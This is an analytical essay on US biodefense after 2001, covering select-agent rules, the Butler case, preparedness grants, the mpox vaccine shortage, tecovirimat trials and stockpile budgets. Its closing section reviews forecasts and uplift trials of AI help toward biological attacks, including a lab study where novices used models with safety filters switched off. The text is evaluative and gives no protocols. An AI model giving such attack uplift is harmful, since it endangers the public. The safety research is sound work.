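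I think NIAID was probably right that most of the money was new, and the signers were probably right that their part of bacteriology was losing ground. It's much less clear that biodefense caused the loss. The best argument that it did is that Congress can double a budget in a year but training a bacteriologist takes much longer, so some of the scientists who took biodefense grants must have given up other projects. NIAID did not deny that scientists were changing fields, but said they were still adding to knowledge about infectious disease. That is true, but it doesn't show what they would have discovered otherwise.

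Some of the argument was about the threat itself. A Washington Post editorial criticised the signers for not understanding the threat. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that intelligence officials had become more cautious and now spoke of terrorists acquiring biological weapons "over time". Someone who thought an attack was close could accept every figure in the letter and still think the change in priorities was justified.

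### Papers per million dollars

Scientists who worked on dangerous microbes faced new legal restrictions. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose and barred some people, including anyone convicted of a serious crime, from handling select agents. The 2002 bioterrorism law added registration and background checks. Some scientists feared that these rules would drive researchers away and slow government-funded work on vaccines and drugs.

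Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for this damage in the scientific literature on anthrax and Ebola. They counted papers, authors and new authors each year, tracked which organisations published together, and divided the number of papers by research funding. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections and is not a select agent.

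Most of the feared damage did not occur. The number of papers and researchers grew after 2002, more organisations took part, and research did not become concentrated in a few institutions. But authors came and went more quickly than before, which did not happen in the control field. Morse (2015), a CDC scientist who helped design the original select-agent rules, suggested in *Pathogen Security* that some of those who left may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

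Changes in international collaboration are hard to attribute to the rules. Joint papers by American and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola and less common for anthrax. The anthrax decline occurred only in work that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, though the rules should have had their greatest effect on work that did.

The most striking result was the fall in papers per dollar. Morse gives the figures, from which the cost of each paper follows:

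| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 |

Graber, in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, said that the control's figures had stayed the same. Morse's account is probably more reliable because it includes the numbers. If research on the control, an unregulated microbe, also became about 50% more expensive, the rules can't explain the whole increase for anthrax and Ebola. Relative to the control, the cost of a paper rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

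Even these smaller increases may have little to do with the rules. Scientists publish their results years after a grant begins, so a sudden rise in funding temporarily lowers the number of papers per dollar even if everyone works as fast as before. Anthrax money was also increasingly meant for developing vaccines and drugs, and a million dollars spent testing a vaccine on monkeys may produce one paper or none. Morse adds that laboratory animals had become more expensive and that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Anthrax and Ebola were both select agents, so the rules alone do not explain why the cost per paper rose so much more for anthrax.

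Dias and colleagues may also have mismeasured funding. One of the two funding databases they used was also the source for the microbiologists' letter. NIAID had warned that searching it by keyword was misleading, because more grant summaries mentioned plague than involved plague bacteria. After 2001, applicants had a good reason to mention anthrax. If the search picked up grants that only mentioned it, the study would have overstated the money spent on anthrax research and made that research look less productive than it was.

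Still, scientists' accounts strongly suggest that the rules slowed their work. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant that some researchers said their work took twice as long because of the paperwork. They had to record exact volumes even when moving a few drops from one container to another. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, waited about a month for clearance to enter a BSL-4 laboratory in 1998, but by 2010 newcomers waited six to nine months to start training at BSL-3. Morse cites surveys from 2004 and 2005 in which about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had spent research money on security improvements.

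Some institutions reduced this kind of work or stopped it. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues interviewed scientists, safety staff and public health laboratories about the burdens of the rules for *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018). Many institutions had limited the number of people in their select-agent programmes and taken fewer visiting scientists, which left fewer places for training. The interviews don't show how common this was, and Berger and colleagues acknowledge that few if any figures existed on the lost research.

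The benefits of the rules are even harder to measure. Between 2004 and 2010 laboratories submitted 727 reports of losses and releases of select agents, none involving theft. This is consistent with the rules working, but thefts may have been very rare anyway, and anyone with some training can isolate many of these microbes from nature. In one survey 93% of researchers agreed that the government should regulate select agents, and many thought the background checks were the most effective part of the rules. The government later reserved its strictest security requirements for 13 of the 65 agents and toxins on the list, which seems a sensible way to reduce the burden.

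### The prosecution of Thomas Butler

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. Dozens of FBI agents arrived in Lubbock to investigate. Butler signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but later withdrew it and said investigators had misled him.

Prosecutors eventually charged him with 69 offences. In December a jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI about the vials and of most of the other charges that involved plague. It convicted him on 47 counts, most of which concerned payments from drug companies for clinical trials. Three concerned a package of plague samples he had sent to Tanzania without the required export permit and with a misleading label. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

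His supporters thought the government had pursued a respected scientist for paperwork offences after failing to prove anything worse. During the case, the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine wrote to the attorney general, worried that it would discourage other scientists from working on dangerous microbes. The prosecutors' defenders could answer that an export permit for plague is more than paperwork, and that the financial convictions were unrelated to biodefense.

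Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes an even more ordinary alleged offence. Tomas Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, was told to clear out a broken freezer and kept some of the anthrax-infected tissue samples he found in it. Prosecutors charged him under the PATRIOT Act with unjustified possession of a select agent. His supervisors said that graduate students were taught to save old specimens.

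These cases may well have frightened people. In a survey that Morse cites, many researchers worried that breaking the rules by accident would harm their careers, and several prominent scientists announced that they would rather leave the field than comply. But Dias and colleagues found more people entering anthrax and Ebola research during those years, so fear of prosecution can't have outweighed the attraction of the new money. The fear might still have affected who stayed, or made scientists slower to report a missing vial. Slower reporting would be serious, because a laboratory can't investigate a loss that nobody has reported, and publication counts would not reveal the problem.

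### Health departments and the smallpox campaign

State and local health departments had more to gain from biodefense than the microbiologists did. In 2002 the federal government offered them nearly $1 billion for preparedness, about 14 times as much as the year before. Many badly needed the money. The Nation's *Waiting for Bioterror* cited a CDC report that 78% of public health officials lacked advanced training. It also described how inexperienced technicians contaminated New York City's public health laboratory during the anthrax crisis by forgetting to turn on an exhaust fan.

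The case for the grants was that health departments use many of the same skills in a natural outbreak as in an attack. *Preparing for and Preventing Bioterrorism*, published in Issues in Science and Technology soon after the anthrax letters, argued that strengthening public health was the key to making the country safer. Departments used the money to hire epidemiologists, improve their laboratories and set up ways of reaching hospitals at any hour, all of which would also help in an outbreak of influenza or food poisoning.

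Sidel, Gould and Cohen (2002), in *Bioterrorism Preparedness*, feared that the new programmes would weaken efforts to prevent other serious threats, such as emerging diseases and pollution. For example, a department might hire an epidemiologist with a bioterrorism grant but have her spend the year planning the response to an attack.

The smallpox campaign made that fear more plausible. Months after the first large grants arrived, the federal government asked the same departments to vaccinate hundreds of thousands of people. Local officials complained that this was taking nurses away from routine work such as tuberculosis control and childhood vaccination. Historians Markowitz and Rosner concluded, in a study for the Milbank Memorial Fund, that the shift in federal attention to smallpox and Iraq had "lessened the early potential" of the grants to improve public health. They also partly blamed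 the states' financial crises. Some services would therefore have suffered even without the smallpox campaign, and the federal money may have saved jobs that states would otherwise have cut.

Low turnout also made each vaccination expensive, because much of the work was done before anyone arrived at a clinic. For example, if a department spends $100,000 on training, screening forms and clinics for 1,000 volunteers and all of them come, each vaccination costs $100. If only 8% come, the share of the federal target that was reached nationally, each one costs $1,250, and staff have spent almost as much time as if everyone had come.

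By 2004 the same three critics, Cohen, Gould and Sidel, thought events had proved them right. In *The pitfalls of bioterrorism preparedness* (2004), they wrote that the programmes had "contributed to death, illness, and waste of public health resources without evidence of benefit". They had good grounds for saying that the evidence for a smallpox threat was weak and that the anthrax in the letters probably came from an American laboratory. But they also wrote that several deaths had resulted from smallpox vaccination, a claim that goes well beyond the medical findings on the volunteers and troops who died.

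The phrase "without evidence of benefit" was also too harsh, at least for the grants. GAO reported in 2004 that states had made progress in preparing for bioterrorism, although they had not met the goals for 2002. The clearest lasting gain was the spread of BSL-3 public health laboratories to every state, because they can test for tuberculosis as well as anthrax.

*Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* reports that before 2001, separate teams generally prepared for infectious diseases, toxic chemicals and hurricanes. The attacks led the government to invest in emergency preparedness as a field of its own, although much of the early effort focused on bioterrorism.

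Health departments found it harder to keep staff than laboratories, because an epidemiologist on a preparedness grant needs a salary every year and the grants shrank in later budgets. Departments that had relied on the grants had to find the money elsewhere or lay people off.

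## How the stockpile and the new institutions performed in later outbreaks

The United States has since used many of its biodefense purchases in natural outbreaks. The 2022 mpox outbreak was the most informative. Mpox, formerly called monkeypox, usually causes fever and a painful rash, and its virus is a close relative of the smallpox virus. The disease had rarely spread far outside Africa until that spring, when it reached dozens of countries, mainly through sex between men. The United States already owned two smallpox vaccines and a smallpox drug, and officials expected all three to work against mpox.

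### The vaccine shortage of 2022

One of the vaccines, ACAM2000, succeeded Dryvax, which was given to health workers in 2003. The stockpile held plenty of ACAM2000, but doctors hardly used it. Like Dryvax, it contains a live virus that multiplies in the body, which can be dangerous for people with weakened immune systems, and many of the men at risk of mpox had HIV. The other was Jynneos, the MVA vaccine that HHS had bought through BioShield from the Danish company Bavarian Nordic. The virus in Jynneos can't multiply in human cells, and HHS had wanted it for people who could not safely take the older vaccine.

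When the first American monkeypox case appeared in May 2022, the stockpile had only 2,400 usable doses of the Jynneos vaccine, enough for 1,200 people, because almost all of its supply had expired. About 28 million doses passed their three-year expiry date by 2017, according to a New York Times investigation relayed by Becker's Hospital Review, and officials repeatedly chose not to replace them. ASCP's *Nearly 20M Doses Of Monkeypox Vaccine Reportedly Expired In US Before Outbreak* (2022), drawing on the same investigation, reports that the stockpile once held about 20 million doses. The 28 million figure is probably higher because it includes doses that expired over several years.

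Officials let the vaccine expire because they were paying Bavarian Nordic to develop a longer-lasting freeze-dried version. In the meantime, the company stored the equivalent of about 15.9 million doses in bulk, which it could put into vials later. This was a sensible way to save money if the main worry was smallpox, because ACAM2000 would have covered most people in the first weeks of an attack. It worked badly for mpox, because the country needed Bavarian Nordic's safer vaccine quickly.

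The government also owned more than a million finished doses at the manufacturer, Bavarian Nordic, according to *US to get 36,000 more monkeypox vaccine doses this week, HHS says* (2022), but many could not be used until regulators had cleared the company's plant. By mid-June the stockpile had about 72,000 doses. On 1 July HHS (2022) announced an order for 2.5 million more, with deliveries from late 2022 to early 2023, and two weeks later it ordered another 2.5 million. Becker's Hospital Review reported that one of Bavarian Nordic's facilities was closed for building work at the time. Regulators also looked into using expired doses, and the company's chief executive said in Endpoints News' *US considers use of expired monkeypox vaccines amid rising demand for doses* that about half a million of them might still be good.

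ASPR defended its record. It had ordered 372,000 doses when the country had only 35 known cases, more than it needed for ring vaccination, the plan at the time. But many patients could not name their partners, so health workers could not find the contacts they were supposed to vaccinate, the same "race to trace" problem that Kaplan had described for a more severe disease. In late June the government began offering the vaccine more widely to men at risk, and demand far exceeded supply. About 1.1 million doses were available by the end of July, some ten weeks after the first case and close to the peak of the outbreak.

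In August 2022 the FDA authorised clinics to inject a fifth of the usual dose into the skin instead of a full dose under it, so that one vial could serve up to five people. *U.S. MPV Vaccine Supply Strategy* (2023) reported that 1,257,943 doses had been given by August 2023, although only 951,788 vials had been distributed. The FDA made the change under its emergency use authority, which dates from the BioShield Act.

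### How well the vaccine worked

Estimates of the vaccine's effectiveness vary widely. In studies that Bavarian Nordic submitted to European regulators, as summarised by Medthority, one dose prevented between 35% and 89% of mpox cases. The lowest estimate had a confidence interval from −2% to 59%, so it was compatible with no protection. The CDC puts the protection from two doses at 66% to 89%.

These studies compared people who chose to be vaccinated with people who did not, and the two groups may have behaved differently. Cases fell from August partly because many men had fewer sexual partners. The vaccine almost certainly prevented some illness, but nobody can say exactly how much of the decline it caused.

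A larger supply in May 2022 would probably have prevented more cases. The outbreak therefore only partly supports the original purchase. BioShield had paid to ensure that a suitable vaccine existed and that a factory could make it, but most of the doses it bought had expired before anyone needed them.

### The trials of tecovirimat

HHS bought the smallpox antiviral tecovirimat, now called TPOXX, from SIGA Technologies under its earlier brand name, Arestvyr. HHS's *BARDA supports first Project BioShield contract for smallpox drug* (2011) announced the $433 million contract, which was controversial from the start. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that senior officials had blocked other firms from competing and had replaced the government's lead negotiator after SIGA complained. In 2018 HHS agreed to a further contract worth up to $629 million, which included an intravenous form of the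 drug.

The FDA approved the drug for smallpox in 2018 under its Animal Rule, which allows approval based on animal experiments when human trials would be impossible or unethical. The human data came from safety studies in healthy volunteers. Mpox gave researchers their first chance to test whether the drug helped patients with a related disease. They ran four randomised trials in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was receiving a placebo. In the table below, clade I is the more severe type of mpox virus, found mainly in central and east Africa, and clade II is the type that caused the 2022 outbreak.

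| Trial | Place | Type of virus | Patients randomised | Tecovirimat compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALM007 | Democratic Republic of Congo | Clade I | 597 | Median of 7 days to healing, against 8 |
| STOMP | United States and several other countries | Clade II | 412 | 83% healed by day 29, against 84% |
| UNITY | Argentina, Brazil, Switzerland | Clade II | 480 | 13.4 days until active lesions had healed in both groups |
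| PLATINUM-UK | United Kingdom | Clade II | 35 | No faster healing |

PALM007, the first trial to report, came closest to showing a benefit. In *Tecovirimat for Clade I MPXV Infection in the Democratic Republic of Congo*, Ali, Alonga and colleagues (2025) calculated a hazard ratio of 1.13, meaning that at any given time patients on the drug were 13% more likely to heal. The confidence interval ran from 0.97 to 1.31, so the difference could easily have been chance. Of all the patients in the trial, 1.7% died, compared with 4.6% of reported mpox patients in the country in 2023. The supportive care that all trial patients received may have saved more lives than the drug did, though the trial may also have enrolled people who were less ill than average.

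The STOMP trial found no sign that tecovirimat helped patients with mpox (Zucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2026, *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox*). Two-thirds of the patients received the drug for 14 days and the rest received a placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.98, and the drug did not reduce severe pain or clear the virus faster. NIAID had stopped enrolment early because the drug was clearly not working.

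The third trial, UNITY, showed no clinical benefit from tecovirimat for mpox, regardless of patients' age, HIV status or number of lesions, according to its sponsor, the French agency ANRS MIE (*Large international trial UNITY reports no clinical benefit from tecovirimat for mpox*, 2025). The British trial, PLATINUM, was too small to add much, with 18 patients on the drug and 17 on placebo (*PLATINUM Trial results*, 2024).

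In March 2026 the European Union's drug regulator, EMA, recommended that doctors stop using tecovirimat for mpox. It kept the drug's approval for smallpox, for which there are still no human data.

### What the trials mean for smallpox

Defenders of the drug say the trial patients got it too late. On average, the patients started treatment six to nine days after their symptoms began. In the monkey experiments behind the original approval, 83% of animals survived when treatment began four days after infection, 50% survived when it began after six days, and none survived without it.

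Rössler, Aid and colleagues tested this explanation directly in *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques* (2026). They infected 32 monkeys in four groups of eight and started the drug on day 2, 5 or 9, or not at all. When treatment began on day 2, only two of the eight monkeys developed lesions that progressed beyond flat spots. Starting on day 5 helped less, and starting on day 9 hardly helped. The drug did not make existing lesions heal faster in any group, so healing time may have been a poor outcome measure for the human trials.

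SIGA paid for the study and its employees helped design it, and the people who counted the lesions knew which animals had received the drug. This makes the lesion counts less trustworthy, though the effect of early treatment was large and virus levels in the blood showed the same pattern. The human evidence on timing is much weaker. In PALM007 the hazard ratio was 1.16 for patients treated within seven days of first symptoms and 1.00 for those treated later. SIGA's chief executive found the early hints encouraging, while NIAID statistician Lori Dodd said the differences were too small to matter, according to Medical Brief's *Japan approves mpox drug that failed two efficacy trials*.

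The trials could not show whether tecovirimat saves lives, the main purpose of a smallpox drug. About ten people died in PALM007. A trial would need roughly 2,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of a 1.7% death rate. Smallpox was far deadlier, so a drug that did little for a mild rash might still be very useful against it. The FDA has said that the mpox results don't mean tecovirimat will fail against smallpox. Timothy Wilkin, who chaired STOMP, told Science, "I would not feel comfortable counting on its efficacy," and thought the agency should reconsider the drug's approval.

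Wilkin's caution seems right for patients who already have a rash, and most smallpox patients would see a doctor only after they felt ill. The drug looks more promising for people who are exposed but not yet sick, especially those found too late for the vaccine to protect them. Doctors would have to find them quickly, so the drug's value depends partly on contact tracers, who struggled in 2022.

If the trial results have led officials to think the drug is half as likely to save a patient as they thought in 2011, a smallpox attack would have to be twice as likely for buying more to be worth the cost. ASPR still expects to need about $325 million over five years to replace capsules and intravenous doses. BARDA and NIH want a different smallpox drug in case the virus becomes resistant to this one, and the trials give them another reason to look for it.

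### Ebola, Marburg and botulism

BioShield had still bought nothing specifically for Ebola when the West African epidemic, which killed more than 11,000 people, began in 2014. Researchers tested a vaccine, now called Ervebo, in Guinea in 2015. Among people vaccinated promptly, nobody fell ill ten or more days after vaccination. In a later trial in the Congo, about a third of patients given either of two antibody treatments, now called Inmazeb and Ebanga, died, compared with about half of those given an older antibody treatment. BARDA supported Ervebo, Inmazeb and Ebanga, and the evidence that they work is much better than the evidence for tecovirimat.

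The stockpile has limits in practice. When Ebola broke out in the Congolese province of Kasai in September 2025, American officials hand-carried diagnostic tests there from the stockpile and released doses of the Ebola treatment Inmazeb. Even so, 45 of the 64 patients died. Some had probably fallen ill before help arrived, so the deaths don't show that the treatment failed.

All the licensed products are for the Zaire species of Ebola virus. There are none for the Sudan or Bundibugyo species or for the related Marburg virus. In July 2026 BARDA was preparing to start work on products for Bundibugyo, with an outbreak already under way.

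When Marburg virus appeared in Ethiopia in November 2025, BARDA was already funding an experimental vaccine, and a trial began 24 days after officials confirmed the first cases. Researchers vaccinated 527 people, but the outbreak ended before they could learn whether the vaccine worked. The trial produced useful safety data and showed that the agencies could move quickly.

Botulism antitoxin is used more regularly. A few Americans get botulism, which causes paralysis, every year from badly preserved food or infected wounds. CDC doctors advise hospitals at any hour and send antitoxin from supplies held at ports of entry. But natural cases could not have justified the size of the purchase. Even with 1,000 patients a year, far more than the country sees, the 200,000 doses ordered through BioShield would last 200 years if they didn't expire.

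Anthrax products have also helped a few people. In 2024 a Louisiana welder with a rare form of the disease received an antibody from the stockpile after a new CDC test identified the toxin-producing bacteria in hours rather than days, and he recovered. The stockpile also sent vaccine to people exposed while examining dead cattle in Wyoming and Utah.

### COVID-19

Biodefense contributed most to the COVID-19 response through institutions rather than stored products. NIH scientists had spent years studying the spike protein of related coronaviruses and had worked out how to hold the protein in a shape that a vaccine could copy. BARDA knew how to pay companies to develop and manufacture vaccines at the same time, and it gave Moderna up to $483 million in April 2020. The FDA authorised the first two vaccines for emergency use that December. It granted the first full approval eight months later,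 when about 200 million Americans had already received at least one dose.

That authority may be the most valuable thing in the BioShield Act, and it cost very little. Congress could perhaps have passed an emergency law in 2020 instead, but having the procedure ready removed one source of delay. The procedure also slowed testing, because once HHS had declared an emergency, hospital and university laboratories needed the FDA's permission to use their own COVID-19 tests. The CDC's test kits had a faulty component, so for several weeks in February 2020 the country could test very few people.

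The stockpile was poorly prepared for a long respiratory pandemic. Officials had handed out about 85 million of its N95 respirators, masks that filter fine particles, during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never replaced most of them. Extra manufacturing capacity also proved unreliable. BARDA had helped pay for a factory in Baltimore, run by the anthrax vaccine maker Emergent, to produce vaccines in an emergency. In 2021 workers there contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, ruining up to 15 million doses.

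### Did anthrax vaccine crowd out masks?

The New York Times reported in March 2021 that Emergent's anthrax vaccines had taken nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget for much of the previous decade. This is the best evidence that biodefense purchases displaced general supplies. Both came out of the same annual budget, so each extra dose of anthrax vaccine left less money for masks.

HHS could legally spend BioShield money only on countermeasures to declared material threats, so it could not have used the fund to build up a general supply of respirators. Without that restriction, the $652 million it committed to MVA vaccine by 2014 would have bought, at a dollar each, more than seven times as many respirators as the stockpile gave out in 2009. Biodefence spending mostly displaced supplies like these later, when the stockpile had to replace expired products from its ordinary budget.

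It is also uncertain what officials would have done with the savings. Congress had paid for many of the original masks with special influenza money and did not provide enough to replace them. If anthrax vaccine had been cheaper, Congress might have given the stockpile less. Still, officials knew the masks were gone and kept buying the vaccine.

### Would the products have existed anyway?

Some vaccines owe much more to the alarm about bioterrorism than others. Jynneos probably owes the most, because smallpox had no patients and mpox was neglected before 2022, so few investors would have paid for a safer smallpox vaccine. Canadian government scientists invented the Ebola vaccine, and the 2014 epidemic brought in money from many countries, so BARDA may have sped up its development more than made it possible. Pfizer and BioNTech developed their COVID-19 vaccine without BARDA development money,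 but they had a large advance order from the US government and used the spike design that NIH scientists had helped create.

ASPR counts the use of a product as a benefit in its list of BioShield's successes. The July 2024 list includes "two smallpox antivirals used to curb the mpox outbreak". One of these, tecovirimat, failed its first randomised trial the following month. Thousands of patients had taken the drug by then, and it had probably not helped most of them. A fair count of co-benefits would include only products that improved patients' health or whose use gave doctors information they needed. Tecovirimat meets the second criterion, because it is better to discover the drug's limits in an mpox outbreak than in a smallpox attack.

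Some of the benefits were planned. Jynneos had been licensed for monkeypox as well as smallpox since 2019, and doctors already treated natural botulism with antitoxin. The emergency authorisation law was meant for unforeseen products, though legislators were thinking mainly of attacks. The benefit from coronavirus research was less deliberate. NIH supported that research because of earlier natural outbreaks, and some of the funding had little to do with bioterrorism, so not all of the benefit can be credited to the warnings of the 1990s.

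Spending the same money directly on natural outbreaks would probably have saved more lives. Mpox had spread in Congo for decades, but the country received its first large vaccine deliveries only in 2024, years after the United States let 28 million doses expire. Sending those doses would have been difficult, since neither the FDA nor any regulator in Africa had approved the vaccine yet. But a programme designed for mpox would have run trials there much earlier, and these might have shown in time that tecovirimat did little for patients with a rash.

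The weakness of this argument is political. Congress funded BioShield because it feared an attack, and was not choosing between spending $5.6 billion on that programme and spending it on African outbreaks and masks. Without that fear, it might have spent much of the money on something else, as NIAID argued about its research budget.

### The institutions in 2026

The agencies that came out of the alarms still exist, but the ones that buy and deliver products are getting smaller. ASPR's budget plan shows the administration's proposals for FY2026 beside the amounts for FY2025, in millions of dollars:

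| Agency | FY2025 | FY2026 proposed |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 2,148 | 1,783 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 750 |
| NIH | 2,852 | 3,497 |
| CDC | 440 | 410 |
| FDA | 261 | 234 |

The total is about $6.7 billion in both years because the rise at NIH offsets the cuts elsewhere. That rise may not be real, since NIH warns in the same document that its figures overstate the relevant work because they follow categories that NIAID has dropped in a reorganisation. Excluding NIH, the proposal was to cut funding by 17%.

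In August 2025 HHS also began winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. The first two COVID-19 vaccines that the FDA authorised in 2020 used mRNA. ASPR's plan nevertheless gives high priority to vaccine methods that companies can adapt quickly to a new disease. Other methods may meet that need, but mRNA was the one that had already done so in a pandemic.

HHS announced in March 2025 that it would move ASPR into the CDC, though the July 2026 plan still lists them separately. By March 2026 the FDA had approved or cleared 110 BARDA-supported products, up from 86 in January 2024. The FDA has also licensed the freeze-dried form of Jynneos, and BARDA plans to buy it, partly to replace doses the country used in 2022. Stockpile officials expect to take over the cost of Jynneos in FY2027 and estimate it at $120 million a year. ASPR warns that without more money the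 government may lose products that have no commercial market.

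## What forecasts and trials say about AI-enabled biological attack

The newest warnings of biological attack concern large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic makes Claude, fears that they will give expert help to "malicious (but otherwise average) people". Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes him as writing that if many of those people had an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". William Patrick gave much the same warning in 1995, but researchers have now estimated the danger in percentages and tested part of it in a laboratory.

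Most of the tests try to measure uplift, which is how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to carry out a harmful task. The chance of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out and whether anyone stops them.

### The expert survey

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 successful generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The experts also gave estimates that assumed AI had reached various levels of skill, and for several of those levels the median rose to 1.5%. The generalists gave similar answers.

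The chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade would be about 3% if the annual risk stayed at 0.3%, and about 14% if it stayed at 1.5%. The higher risk would mean at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

The experts thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% in a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models proprietary and hard to trick, and sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

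One of the skills that raised the estimate to 1.5% was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why experiments have gone wrong. Most participants expected AI to do this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey.

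A second survey gives some reason to doubt that the risk is now 1.5% a year. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people about a slightly broader event after o3 had matched the virologists, and their median forecast was again 0.3%. The two surveys had different forecasters, so their results don't contradict each other. But the first panel may have treated the test as a sign of wider abilities that o3 turned out not to have.

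The second group's estimates varied widely, with a quarter of the group putting the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more. Their definition of "human-caused" also included accidents, so part of the 0.3% reflects the risk of a laboratory leak rather than an attack.

### A model of the lone attacker

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, breaks the risk into steps. It considers only attacks by one to five people, acting without a terrorist organisation or a state, that use contagious diseases and kill more than 10,000 people within three years. This excludes the anthrax letters and Aum Shinrikyo's efforts.

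For each of three groups, he estimated how many people could make a virus in a laboratory, how many of those would avoid being stopped, and how many would try in a given year. He then multiplied the result by the chance that a release would start an epidemic, which he put at 20%, and by the likely number of deaths. In his main AI scenario, a model guides people through the laboratory work and the planning.

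| Group | People | Could make a virus, now | With AI coach | Would try each year, now | With AI coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.3 per million | 0.3 per million |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 per million | 0.02 per million |

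The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0% with the AI coach. Given the 20% chance that a release starts an epidemic, these figures imply about one release every 130 years without the coach and one every 20 years with it. Roughly 70% of the increase comes from the graduates. Righetti assumed that AI would make them twice as likely to try and much more likely to succeed.

Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, and Righetti valued the extra 12,000 at about $100 billion. The 90% range for the higher figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000. The 14,000 is the median of many simulated results, and the average is probably several times higher because a few simulations produce enormous death tolls. A government trying to minimise expected deaths should use the average, but its decision would then depend on the most speculative part of the model.

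Six specialists and five generalist forecasters reviewed Righetti's analysis and gave slightly lower estimates, with the annual chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their agreement suggests the arithmetic is sound, but it is weaker support than 11 independent estimates would be, because they had all seen the analysis.

Willingness to attack is probably the hardest input to estimate. Because the model multiplies its inputs, overestimating willingness by a factor of ten would make the final risk estimate ten times too high. The estimate could also be too low, since Righetti left out states, larger groups and diseases like anthrax that don't spread between people. The model is most useful for showing which assumption two people disagree about.

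### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested one of those inputs directly. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly given access to the internet and to leading AI models with the safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked without a teacher for eight weeks, in up to 39 sessions of four hours.

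The main measure was how many people completed all three tasks that resemble steps in making a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%). By a standard calculation from those counts, AI could plausibly have lowered the completion rate by up to about ten percentage points or raised it by up to about seven.

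This is some evidence that mid-2025 models fell short of Righetti's scenario, in which ten more graduates in every hundred could make influenza virus. The comparison is rough because the researchers made the task easier than a real attempt by supplying the laboratory and materials and simplifying some of the work, but a determined attacker could spend longer than eight weeks.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

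Other results slightly favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner on average, compared with 55% of the others. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it makes a very large effect unlikely.

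The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure beforehand, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from, which limits bias. Righetti was an author of the trial, the first survey and the GovAI model, so these three pieces of evidence are less independent than they look.

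### Why AI helped so little

Novices gained far more from similar models when the work was done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*) gave novices difficult biology problems, some lasting up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

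Only 57 people took part, and ten of them did all the written and multiple-choice tests. The study is still good evidence that AI gives beginners better answers, but it can't show whether they could use those answers in a laboratory. The models alone often did better than the novices they were helping, so some novices evidently used them badly.

A common explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing experiments rather than reading about them. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment.

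SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the virology test, and the RAND Corporation analysed the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports that the models also frequently gave incorrect advice. In one comparison, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method, while a 2026 model got both right.

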